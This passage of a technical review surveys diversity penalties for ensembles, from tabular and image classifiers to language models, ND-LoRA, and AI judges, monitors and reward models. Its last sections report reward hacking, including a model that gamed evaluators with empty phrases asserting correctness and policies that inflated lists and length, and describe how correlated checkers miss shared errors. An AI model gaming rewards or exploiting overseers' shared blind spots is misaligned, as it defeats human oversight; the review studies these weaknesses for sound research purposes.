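| 0.3 | 2.9% | 72.1% | 1.7% | 86.5% | 0.003 | 0.472 |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 72.3% | 3.0% | 86.7% | 0.022 | 0.452 |
| 1 | 15.4% | 73.0% | 4.4% | 86.7% | 0.034 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 16.5% | 73.0% | 5.1% | 86.8% | 0.041 | 0.441 |
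| 3 | 16.1% | 72.6% | 5.9% | 86.9% | 0.033 | 0.441 |

At the smallest σ, the members are almost copies of one another, and raising the rank makes little difference. Accuracy generally improves as the members become more different, then levels off or falls. For house prices, the members' average error can also be calculated, because it equals the ensemble's error plus the spread. Between σ = 0.1 and σ = 2, the members' average squared error rises by about 4%, from about 0.226 to 0.236, while the ensemble's falls by 13%, from about 0.225 to 0.194. A diversity penalty is meant to produce this kind of trade-off.

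Starting values do not always have such a lasting effect. When *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* applied its penalties to TreeNet for only the first three passes through the data, the ensemble did no better than one without a penalty. The multiplication in Choi and colleagues' formula may preserve the differences between members. When they added AₖBₖᵀ to W instead, with the same rank and number of members, the members soon became much more alike.

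More diversity is not always better with this method either. On nine data sets, Choi and colleagues compared 16 of their members with 32 members of TabM, an earlier method that corresponds roughly to BatchEnsemble. With σ = 1 and the best of five ranks for each data set, their method was better on five data sets, by up to 2.6%, and worse on four, by up to 0.8%. Choosing the best of five ranks gives their method some advantage. The best rank was 16 on some data sets but only 1 or 2 on others.

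### Training cost and accuracy at equal compute

Independent training is easy to spread over several machines, because the members don't exchange any information. A developer can train members at different times, replace one whose training failed or add another later. Most penalties compare members on the same batch of data, so the members have to train in step, either in the memory of one machine or on several machines that exchange predictions or features. D-BAT avoids this by training its networks one after another, but the developer has to wait for each to finish before starting the next.

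The softmax-temperature study measured these costs for CIFAR-100 image classifiers. The table compares a single ResNet-50 with two four-member ensembles, all trained on one GPU.

| | Single network | Four separate networks | Four members in a shared network, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23.7 million | 94.8 million | 24.4 million |
| Multiply-adds per image | 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 5.2 billion |
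| Training time | 0.60 hours | 2.42 hours | 2.83 hours |
| Peak training memory | 2.3 GB | 2.3 GB | 7.3 GB |
| Accuracy | 78.3% | 80.9% | 80.8% |

Sharing saves storage but not computation, because every member still needs a full pass through the network. It also uses about three times as much memory during training. With four processors, the separate networks could all train in about 0.6 hours, the time it takes to train one.

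At equal compute, neither approach is consistently more accurate. The shared network did worse with ResNet-18 members (77.8% against 78.2%) and better with WideResNets (84.4% against 83.0%). On ImageNet, where all members started from the same previously trained network, it reached 82.3%, barely above a single network's 82.1% and below the 83.7% of separately trained copies.

These figures don't include the work of tuning. Random starts need no penalty strength, whereas a suitable strength can differ greatly between set-ups. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* used a weight of 0.00001 for negative correlation learning because training became unstable at higher weights, although Shui and colleagues had used 0.1 with other networks. The temperature method is easier to tune, since one setting worked for every network trained from scratch, but previously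 trained networks needed higher temperatures. Controlling diversity through structure also requires tuning. Choi and colleagues ran up to 100 trials per data set, which took 65 hours of processor time, compared with 14 hours for training and testing the chosen settings 15 times each.

Trying five penalty strengths on an ensemble of four means training 20 networks. A developer could use the same computation to train 20 independent members, or four members that each take five times as much computation. The penalty search happens only once, while extra or larger members add computation to every later prediction, so even a small gain from a penalty may justify the search if the ensemble will make many predictions. If training takes up most of the computation, the results from Abe and colleagues' pool suggest that training stronger members is a better use of it.

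## Diversity penalties in language models

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is so expensive that few developers can afford to train several large models just to combine them. A diversity penalty would be valuable if it made a small ensemble, or one whose members share most of their weights, as useful as a larger ensemble of independently trained models. So far it has rarely done so, partly because combining independently pretrained language models already helps a good deal.

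### Independently pretrained models

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how best to use a fixed amount of text when computation is unlimited. They trained models on several passes over only 200 million tokens (words or word fragments). They compared increasingly large single models with ensembles whose members differed only in starting weights and data order. Each ensemble averaged its members' scores. The table gives the loss each approach would eventually reach, extrapolated from models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

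| What grows without limit | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Size of a single model | 3.43 |
| Number of members, 300 million weights each, with the best settings for a single model | 3.34 |
| Number of members, 300 million weights each, with settings chosen for a large ensemble | 3.27 |
| Both number and size of members | 3.17 |

The first comparison doesn't depend entirely on extrapolation, because an actual ensemble of three 300-million-weight models already had a loss below 3.43. Varying only the starting weights, or only the data order, gave most of the benefit.

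The improvement from 3.34 to 3.27 came from changes that made each member worse on its own. Large ensembles did best when each member made more passes over the data and had less weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps weights small, which made each member overfit more. Reeve and Brown had described a diversity penalty as inverse regularisation, and here regularising less had a similar effect without any term linking the members.

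An ensemble of eight still takes eight times as much computation to run as a single member. Kim and colleagues reduced that computation by training one 300-million-weight model on a mix of the original data and text generated by the ensemble. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size.

When fresh text is plentiful, a larger single model is harder to beat. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained two 371-million-weight models and one 759-million-weight model on the same data, and the pair's loss was about 1% lower. A 598-million-weight model trained with the same total computation as the pair, but on more text, tied with it. The single model won most of their comparisons on ordinary text, although its lead generally shrank as models grew. Many ensembles were already ahead on specialised material such as chess games and music notation,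 where members disagree more.

They expect ensembles to catch up because, as members grow, their disagreement falls more slowly than the error they share. For one family of models, they estimate that a pair would overtake a single model trained with the same total compute once each member has between 20 billion and 750 billion weights. For another family, compared at equal data, the estimate starts at 2.9 trillion. These ranges are too wide to give much idea of when it will happen.

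Models from different developers can differ in more useful ways than reruns of one model. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) combined forecasts from five language models with similar individual accuracy. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but it was the hardest to replace in the best ensemble because its forecasts were the least correlated with the others'.

### Blocking the features that earlier networks used

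David Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tests whether training can make networks differ more than they do by chance. It begins with MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset that pairs digits with photographs, where networks rely on the digit and ignore the photograph.

Yunis trained a series of small four-layer networks, each from fresh weights. After each round, he split the weight matrices into singular vectors, which rank the directions in a layer's input by how strongly the layer responds to them. He stored the top three from each matrix and barred later networks from using them. If the columns of V are the stored directions for a layer, each later update ∇W to its weights becomes

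∇W(I − VVᵀ),

which removes the part of the update that lies along those directions.

In the early rounds, swapping the digits between the two classes caused errors on nearly every image, while swapping the photographs had almost no effect. In the late rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 70% of images. The networks had learned to use the photographs without needing unlabelled data, which DivDis and D-BAT require. They also became less accurate on ordinary test images, because the photographs are harder to classify than the digits.

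Yunis then used ResNet-18s trained on ten ImageNet classes. To test an ensemble, he froze its members and trained a linear classifier on their combined features to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

| Source of the features | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten networks, random starts | 29.8% |
| Ten networks, earlier directions blocked | 30.4% |
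| Ten networks, similarity penalty | 35.7% |

Blocking directions hardly improved on random starts. Two directions can be perpendicular and still respond to much the same feature. For example, in a layer with ten inputs, one direction might weight the first input by 3 and the others by 1, while another weights the first by 3 and the others by −1. They are perpendicular, because 3 × 3 − 9 × 1 = 0, but both respond most strongly to the first input. A network can also compute an old feature in different units, which the next layer then rearranges. Orthogonal weights failed in much the same way in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*.

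Yunis found that the blocked networks' features were about as similar to one another as those of networks with random starts, which supports this explanation. However, the blocked networks all started from the same weights, so blocking may only have replaced the diversity that random starts would have provided.

### A penalty on similar representations

Yunis's next method, the one in the table's last row, penalised similarity directly, as measured by linear CKA. Let X and Y hold the two networks' features for one batch, with a row for each example and every column centred on zero. Then

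CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. (The thesis prints XYᵀ in the numerator, which must be a slip, because that version would change if a network merely reordered its features.)

Four photographs can cover every combination of cat or dog and indoors or outdoors. If one network records only the animal and another only the place, their CKA is 0. If one records only the animal and the other records both, it is 0.71. If both record only the animal, it is 1, even if one reverses the sign. CKA therefore detects similarity despite the workarounds that defeated blocking. But unlike DICE's conditional redundancy, it penalises networks for sharing the information that identifies the correct class.

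The first network trains normally. Each later one trains on

its own cross-entropy + γ × average CKA with an earlier network over several layers,

where γ is the penalty's weight and the program picks a random earlier network for each batch. With the best weight, γ = 10, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 5.9 points higher than with random starts. This is one of the larger gains from any diversity penalty on a network of ordinary size, but it measures how useful the combined features are for a new task, after a new classifier has learned to use them. An ensemble that averages its members' predictions might not benefit in the same way.

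In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, raising the weight of the covariance penalty on features steadily worsened calibration and barely improved the detection of images that resemble the training images but come from outside the training distribution.

### The same penalties on text

Yunis trained ensembles of six small transformer language models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which uses similar words but covers different subjects. A random ensemble again did better on this unfamiliar text than a wider single model, but none of the attempts to increase diversity clearly improved on the random ensemble.

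| Training | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Random starts | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| CKA penalty | 7.69 ± 0.03 |
| Four other versions of the CKA penalty | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Negative correlation learning, whole distribution | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
| Negative correlation learning, correct token only | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
| More weight on an earlier member's errors | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight on tokens that left an earlier member uncertain | 7.65 |

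The largest improvement is 0.03, about the size of the reported spread, and each figure comes from the best of many settings. The thesis also seems to report the same group of ensembles twice, with a loss of 7.65 in one table and 7.68 in another, which is also a difference of 0.03.

The reweighting methods multiply the loss on each token by 1 + γ(1 − p), where p is the probability that an earlier member gave to the correct token, or by a similar factor based on that member's uncertainty. Because they don't reward disagreement, they avoid pushing members away from right answers. But many tokens are hard because nobody could predict them. A story that begins "Once there was a girl named" could continue with hundreds of names, and extra training on that token teaches a model very little.

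Yunis compared the members' gradients to find out why CKA had helped with images but not with text. For each example, the gradient at a layer shows how that layer's features would have to change to improve the prediction. Members with similar gradients therefore need similar corrections on the same examples. The penalty made both features and gradients less alike in the image networks, but in the language models the features became dissimilar while the gradients stayed as similar as in a random ensemble. The language models had met the objective by representing the same information differently, with little change in their predictions.

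Yunis suspects that language models have no spare capacity. A network that separates ten classes of photograph can learn additional features and still fit its training data, whereas a small language model never predicts its training text perfectly and needs nearly everything it can learn. This is plausible, but the two experiments also measured success differently. In the image experiment, a new classifier trained with labels could exploit the networks' unusual features. The language models had to predict Wikipedia text with no further training, and they did very badly, with a loss of 7.68, equivalent to choosing among about 2,200 equally likely tokens. Training a small classifier on the language models' combined features would help distinguish between these explanations.

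### Members with a shared history

A cheaper way to build an ensemble is to let its members share part of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much diversity this costs. Like Lion and colleagues, they copied a partly trained model and continued training the copies with different data orders. Their fitted formula for the share of the diversity gap that this loses, compared with separate runs, is

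0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

The gap shrank by 63% when the copies shared half of their training, and by about 82% when they shared 90%. It was another two to four times smaller in copies that trained only LoRA adapters.

They then tried to recover the lost diversity with a penalty. The next table shows pairs of models with 2.8 million weights that shared 62.5% of their training. One copy then continued training as usual, while the other's training objective also rewarded a larger diversity gap. Losses are in bits per byte of text, and each pair averages its two models' scores.

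| Pair | Average member loss | Diversity gap | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training, β = 0 | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Shared training, β = 0.25 | 1.5432 | 0.0089 | 1.5342 |
| Shared training, β = 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Shared training, β = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Separate training | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

At β = 0.5, the penalty lowers the ensemble's loss by 0.0009. Training the members separately lowers it by 0.0228, or 24 times as much, without making the average member worse. At β = 1, the gap is two thirds of the gap between separate models, but the ensemble's loss is slightly higher than at β = 0.5.

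A developer can also make adapters differ without a penalty. *POETS* (2026) attaches several adapters to one copy of Qwen3-8B and uses their learning rate to control their diversity. In the best run, the adapters' outputs became almost as different as possible within the first 5% of training, then slowly converged. The method was meant to explore many possible answers before settling on one, so early disagreement was useful even when most of the answers were poor.

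### ND-LoRA

The most favourable result for a diversity penalty in a language model also comes from adapters. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (Chakrabarti and Balachundhar, 2025) presents ND-LoRA, a method meant to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that a given text does not support. ND-LoRA runs each input through several parallel streams of one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose 495 million weights stay frozen.

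Each stream has 48 trainable vectors placed before the input and its own adapters in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. An adapter adds BAh to a layer's output, where h is the layer's input and A and B are narrow matrices. With inputs of length 896 and a rank of 16, A and B together hold 28,672 numbers, compared with 802,816 for a full matrix. At the end, a small network mixes the streams' features using weights that depend on the input, and a single output layer turns the mixture into a prediction.

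The training loss is

cross-entropy of the mixed prediction + λ × average over pairs of streams of ‖C − I‖,

where C lists the correlation of every feature in one stream with every feature in the other, at the twentieth of the model's 24 layers. The streams have no losses of their own, so this is joint training with an added penalty. Any dissimilarity between them could partly be learner collusion, which one could check by removing streams at random.

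The penalty, called Barlow Twins, comes from a method for training a network to give similar features for two altered copies of an image. Its target is I, the identity matrix, so it is lowest when each feature correlates perfectly with its counterpart in the other stream and not at all with the other features. With 896 features, two unrelated streams have a penalty of about 30. Two identical streams have a penalty of 0 if their features are uncorrelated with one another, and about 895 if their features are all copies of one feature. The formula therefore pushes identical streams apart only if their features are highly redundant. The streams did become less alike, but the penalty acts on redundancy as well as diversity.

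### The error bound and its assumptions

Chakrabarti and Balachundhar also derive an upper bound on the probability of a large error. They treat each stream's features as the ideal features plus random noise and apply the formula for the variance of an average of correlated predictions. With S streams, average noise variance σ² and an error tolerance δ, the bound is

P(error of at least δ) ≤ v / (v + δ²/σ²), where v = (1 − cD)/S + cD.

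D measures how closely the streams' features align, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), and c is a constant that converts this alignment into a limit on the correlation of their noise. With four streams and δ² = σ², the bound is 50% if cD = 1, 29% if cD = 0.2 and 20% if cD = 0.

The result assumes that the noise averages to zero, which excludes errors that all the streams make consistently, such as those caused by a fact the frozen model never learned. It also assumes that the streams' features have matching signs in every direction that matters for the output. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar support this second assumption with measurements of nearly identical streams, where it is easiest to satisfy.

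The constant c can also be very large, because it is at least the square of the ratio between the output's strongest and weakest responses to the features. If that ratio is 10, c is at least 100, and even a D of 0.15 allows any correlation up to the maximum of 1. The proof also misuses an inequality meant for quantities that average zero, applying it to the size of the error, which cannot be negative. Using Markov's inequality instead would fix this step and give a weaker bound that still falls as v falls.

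The bound explains 94.3% of the variation in reliability across their configurations, but only after they fit c and δ²/σ² to the results. The fit shows that a curve of this shape can describe the data, which is weaker evidence for the bound than predicting the error rates in advance would be.

By a further theorem, if correlation rises as streams are added, the bound first falls and then rises. Suppose the correlation is 0.1 for two streams and grows by 0.1 with each additional one. Then v is 1 for one stream, 0.55 for two, 0.48 for four and 0.74 for eight. Reliability therefore follows an inverted U as streams are added. The theorem doesn't describe the effect of a stronger penalty.

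### Hallucination and recall

The table shows scores in per cent, where higher is better. The single-stream model has a rank-32 adapter, which gives it as many trainable weights as the two-stream version.

| Benchmark | 1 stream | 2 streams | 4 streams | 8 streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, dialogue | 45.8 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 47.5 |
| HaluEval, questions | 36.5 | 40.6 | 45.1 | 37.0 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 40.0 | 48.1 | 50.2 | 45.0 |
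| MemoTrap | 63.4 | 66.6 | 63.5 | 68.9 |
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | 25.1 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 25.9 |
| TruthfulQA, all true answers | 40.3 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Natural Questions (recall) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| TriviaQA (recall) | 18.8 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| PopQA (recall) | 11.1 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 10.3 |

The reported average gain of 14.6% covers the first six rows and uses the best number of streams for each. It is a relative rise in scores, which is larger than the relative fall in errors. On summaries, for example, the score rises from about 40% to 50%, a gain of about a quarter, while the error rate falls by about a sixth. In the HaluEval tasks, the model must judge whether a text contains a hallucination. If half of the texts do, as in the benchmark's usual design, guessing would score 50%, so the largest gains only raise scores from below chance to about chance.

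On the three recall benchmarks, every version with several streams did worse than the single-stream version. The paper's claim that ND-LoRA preserves knowledge relies on choosing the best number of streams for each task, which is one for all three of these benchmarks. A developer who uses four streams for every task gets higher scores on hallucination benchmarks but weaker recall.

### Separating the penalty from the adapters

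Chakrabarti and Balachundhar compared several versions with four streams and about the same number of trainable weights. The last column is the average change on the hallucination benchmarks relative to one stream.

| Adapters | Penalty | Alignment D | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set shared by all streams | No | 0.999 | +0.5% |
| One set shared by all streams | Yes | 0.999 | +1.4% |
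| One set per stream, in all layers | No | 0.354 | +2.9% |
| One set per stream, in all layers | Yes | 0.153 | +4.9% |
| One set per stream, in attention only | Yes | 0.411 | +12.8% |

Separate adapters make the streams differ even without a penalty. The penalty adds 0.9 points when the streams share adapters and 2 points when they don't. Restricting the adapters to attention gives by far the largest gain, 7.9 points, and makes the streams more alike.

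The table has no row for attention-only adapters without the penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributes to the best version. Training that missing version would take about half an hour on one processor. The benefit of attention-only adapters is also uncertain. In another test, on 1,024 examples per task, a similar change raised the hallucination scores by only about 2.6% on average. Scores rose substantially on questions but fell on dialogue and summaries.

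Better evidence for the penalty comes from 51 two-stream runs that differed in the penalty's weight and the layer it acted on. Most hallucination scores improved between the lowest range of weights (0.01 to 0.03) and the highest (0.35 to 0.50). The HaluEval score rose from 32.0% to 39.8% on questions but hardly changed on summaries, and the MemoTrap score rose from 65.6% to 67.3%. However, the model got steadily worse at predicting text as the weight increased, with its loss on Wikipedia rising from 0.786 to 0.814 bits per byte.

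They also tested the role of diversity by copying some features from one stream into another in a trained model. Scores fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Copying makes the streams more alike but also interrupts their processing, so either effect could have caused the drop.

### Why the results differ

Neither ND-LoRA nor the work of Yunis and of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues showed a clear benefit from a diversity penalty on average loss in predicting text. ND-LoRA had a higher loss than its single-stream baseline whether it used two, four or eight streams. Its gains appear only on benchmarks that test whether a model avoids false or unsupported answers. Average loss covers every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with such answers, so a model could get better at avoiding them while predicting ordinary text slightly less well.

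Yunis's language models also started out more diverse than ND-LoRA's streams. His models had separate weights and random initializations, so they were already diverse before he added a penalty. ND-LoRA's streams share a frozen model and are almost identical until they get separate adapters. A penalty therefore has more similarity to reduce in ND-LoRA, though the ablations suggest that the adapters account for most of the reduction. The pairs with a shared history showed that sharing does not guarantee that a penalty will help.

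All of this evidence comes from small models. Yunis's models had eight layers, those in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' penalty experiment had at most 51 million weights, and ND-LoRA used a single model with half a billion weights. Lin and colleagues found gains with adapters on larger models, but these were gains over joint training, not independent training. If Yunis is right that small language models have no spare capacity, larger ones might be able to differ more without losing accuracy. But larger image classifiers usually lost accuracy when a penalty pushed their predictions apart, so there is no strong reason to expect that scale alone would make these penalties work.

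## What the trade-off means for AI judges and reward models

Developers often use language models to check other language models. A judge grades answers, a monitor watches for harmful or dishonest behaviour, and a reward model scores answers so that training can favour the better ones. These checks are useful only if the checker is right where the other model is wrong. When both accept the same false claim, the error goes unflagged, and their agreement may make people trust the claim more. Making checkers differ could help, but a checker that becomes less accurate as a result will miss more false claims.

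### Two checkers and a false claim

Gorbett and colleagues study the simplest case, in which two models separately judge the same fixed claims. The formula for shared errors given earlier then becomes the share of false claims that both models accept:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are now the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is still the error correlation. The table applies it to five invented pairs.

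| First checker's error rate | Second checker's error rate | ρ | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |
| 12% | 12% | 0.26 | 4.2% |
| 8% | 8% | 0.36 | 3.3% |

Cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about a fifth of the shared errors. The benefit disappears if one checker's error rate rises to 15%, or if both rates rise to about 12%. In the last row, the shared error rate falls to the same 3.3% because both checkers are slightly more accurate, with the correlation unchanged.

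This calculation covers only false claims, so the correct label is fixed, and the conditional redundancy of the two verdicts is zero exactly when ρ is zero. A penalty like the one in DICE would therefore act on the right quantity. But a checker that rejected everything would bring the joint error to zero while raising a false alarm on every true claim, so a test of such a penalty on checkers would also have to count false alarms.

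### How alike models' mistakes are

Developers usually rely on incidental diversity, for example by choosing a judge from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how much diversity this provides. Among 71 models that answered the same multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choices. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models tended to share errors, even when they came from different developers.

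A judge that gives the same wrong answer as the model it grades will mark that answer correct. Judges in the study therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated stronger models, because a judge cannot give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the models' probabilities. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

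They also had nine judges grade written answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

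These are correlations. To show that similarity itself causes the bias, Goel and colleagues would need to make a model less similar to others without harming its capabilities, which they call a challenging open problem. Diversity penalties are meant to solve the same problem.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. They read each model's judgement with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe uses logistic regression.

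| Probe | ρ, same family | ρ, different families | Both accept, same family | Both accept, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowers the correlation with both probes, but joint error falls with mass-mean probes and rises with logistic ones. Two of the families had only one model each, and these less accurate than average models could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, joint error with logistic probes is 8.4% for both mixed and same-family pairs. With mass-mean probes, mixing still lowers joint error by about one point, but the difference is no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. Joint error for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor guide to how a particular pair will do.

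Accuracy made a bigger difference than diversity. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' own yes-or-no answers with mass-mean probes, joint error fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Most of the drop came from the p₁p₂ term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Similarly, when ensembles mixed image architectures, the strongest members made better ensembles than the most varied ones.

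### What a panel's votes are worth

With more than two judges, a developer can take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025. They decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli summarised their independence with

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄),

where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. This is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. For ρ̄ = 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of equally correlated judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

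| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, Kohli estimates that judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes would have reached about 94% accuracy. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent performance, even with access to the correct answers.

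The panel might look better in practice than it does in this test because, as with the legal questions, nobody knows in advance which single judge is best. The test also took the majority view of 100 people as the correct label. Those people often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 judge configurations for labelling products in online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, which gave the panel about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still outperformed every individual judge. Adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing one.

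Average correlation also does not show where a different vote matters. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven judges with a separate verification procedure. When at least five judges agreed, the replacement never changed the decision, since one vote cannot overturn such a majority. On 4–3 votes, it raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. In a test ten times larger, a less accurate procedure improved the panel without measurably changing its effective votes.

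If a diversity penalty turns a panel's correct 7–0 verdict into 6–1, the decision stays the same, whereas an average of probabilities would become less confident. Changing one vote in a correct 4–3 verdict could reverse the decision. A penalty that lowers average correlation might therefore help, harm or do nothing, depending on which votes it changes.

### Choosing models for a panel

A developer can also get a diverse panel by selecting from existing models, which doesn't make any of them less accurate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that if models err independently, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate ones. When errors are correlated, the paper's method builds the panel one model at a time, each time adding the model that provides the most information about the correct answer beyond what the panel already provides.

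Suppose true and false claims are equally common and the first model judges 80% of each correctly. Its verdict then gives 0.28 bits of information about whether a claim is true. The next table shows how much a second model would add.

| Second model | Bits added |
|---|---|
| 80% accurate, same errors | 0 |
| 80% accurate, half its errors shared | 0.09 |
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 0.18 |
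| 70% accurate, independent errors | 0.08 |

A model with fully independent errors can be almost ten points less accurate than one that shares half of its errors and still be about as useful to a panel. On two sets of exam questions and one set of film reviews, choosing models by how much information they add consistently gave better panels than choosing them by accuracy alone.

The paper also calculates the lowest error rate an unlimited panel could reach. In its model, each member errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and any two members' scores have correlation r. If every member errs 20% of the time and r is 0.5, even the best way of combining infinitely many members is wrong 11.7% of the time. Lowering r to 0.3 reduces this to 6.2%, but the gain disappears if the members' error rate rises to 25.7%. A very large panel can therefore tolerate a bigger loss of individual accuracy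 than two checkers can, just as a large ensemble could tolerate a bigger rise in member variance.

All of these calculations require labelled examples. When there are no labels, Gorbett and colleagues suggest showing two models a pair of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases in which both accept the false claim and reject the true one, so models that rarely contradict themselves can pass it and still share errors. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, it caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data set.

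### Reward models and the errors that averaging leaves

Errors matter more in a reward model than in a judge, because another model learns from the reward model's scores. A developer trains a reward model on human choices between pairs of answers, then trains a language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model may learn to produce it, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Averaging several reward models should help if they overrate different kinds of answer.

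Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with reward models that were not trained to differ. They pretrained a model five times from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but often picked different answers from a large set of candidates.

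The researchers then used reward models to pick the best of several summaries. When a single reward model made the choice, a larger reward model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five models that had different fine-tuning seeds and 90% with five that had different pretraining seeds. This fits the later finding by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues that language models lose diversity when they share part of their training.

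Some flaws survived in every ensemble because all the members rewarded them, and so their average did too. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

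Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this by splitting each judge's error into a shared part, which is the same for all judges, and an individual part, which is independent of the other judges. Disagreement between judges reveals only the individual part. As in the earlier variance formula, averaging divides the individual variance by the number of judges but leaves the shared variance unchanged.

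Suppose five judges' errors have a shared variance of 0.36 and an individual variance of 0.64, so that the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.36. The error variance of their average is 0.36 + 0.64/5 = 0.49. If a penalty doubles the individual variance and leaves the shared variance unchanged, the judges look more diverse, with twice the disagreement and a correlation of 0.22, but they are worse as a panel because the error variance of their average rises to 0.62.

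Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect the shared part from the judges' scores alone. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, the scores look the same as if long answers deserved that point. A penalty that compares scores without labels therefore cannot distinguish a shared mistake from a shared correct judgement. Labels help only with mistakes that the labelled answers reveal. Eisenstein and colleagues' data, for example, contained few lists and showed no clear human preference about them.

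*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. With more reward models, the trained model approaches the one that is best for their average reward. That is the model people want if the reward models' individual errors cancel, but any bias they share stays in the average, and the trained model is optimized for it.

### Training against several evaluators

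Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics without giving it the answers. Its reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to earn a high reward with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

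Averaging the judgements of four evaluators from different developers made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found patterns that most of the evaluators accepted. Showing a single evaluator the true answers to 1% of the problems worked much better and largely prevented the collapse.

Choosing the best of many candidates puts similar pressure on an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much quality one can lose this way, compared with picking the truly best candidate. Under their assumptions about the errors, the expected loss is at most

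2 √(2v ln K),

where K is the number of candidates and v describes the spread of the average's error. Going from 4 candidates to 64 multiplies this limit by 1.7. To bring it back down, v would have to fall by two thirds. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.36, replacing one judge with any number of them reduces v by at most 64%.

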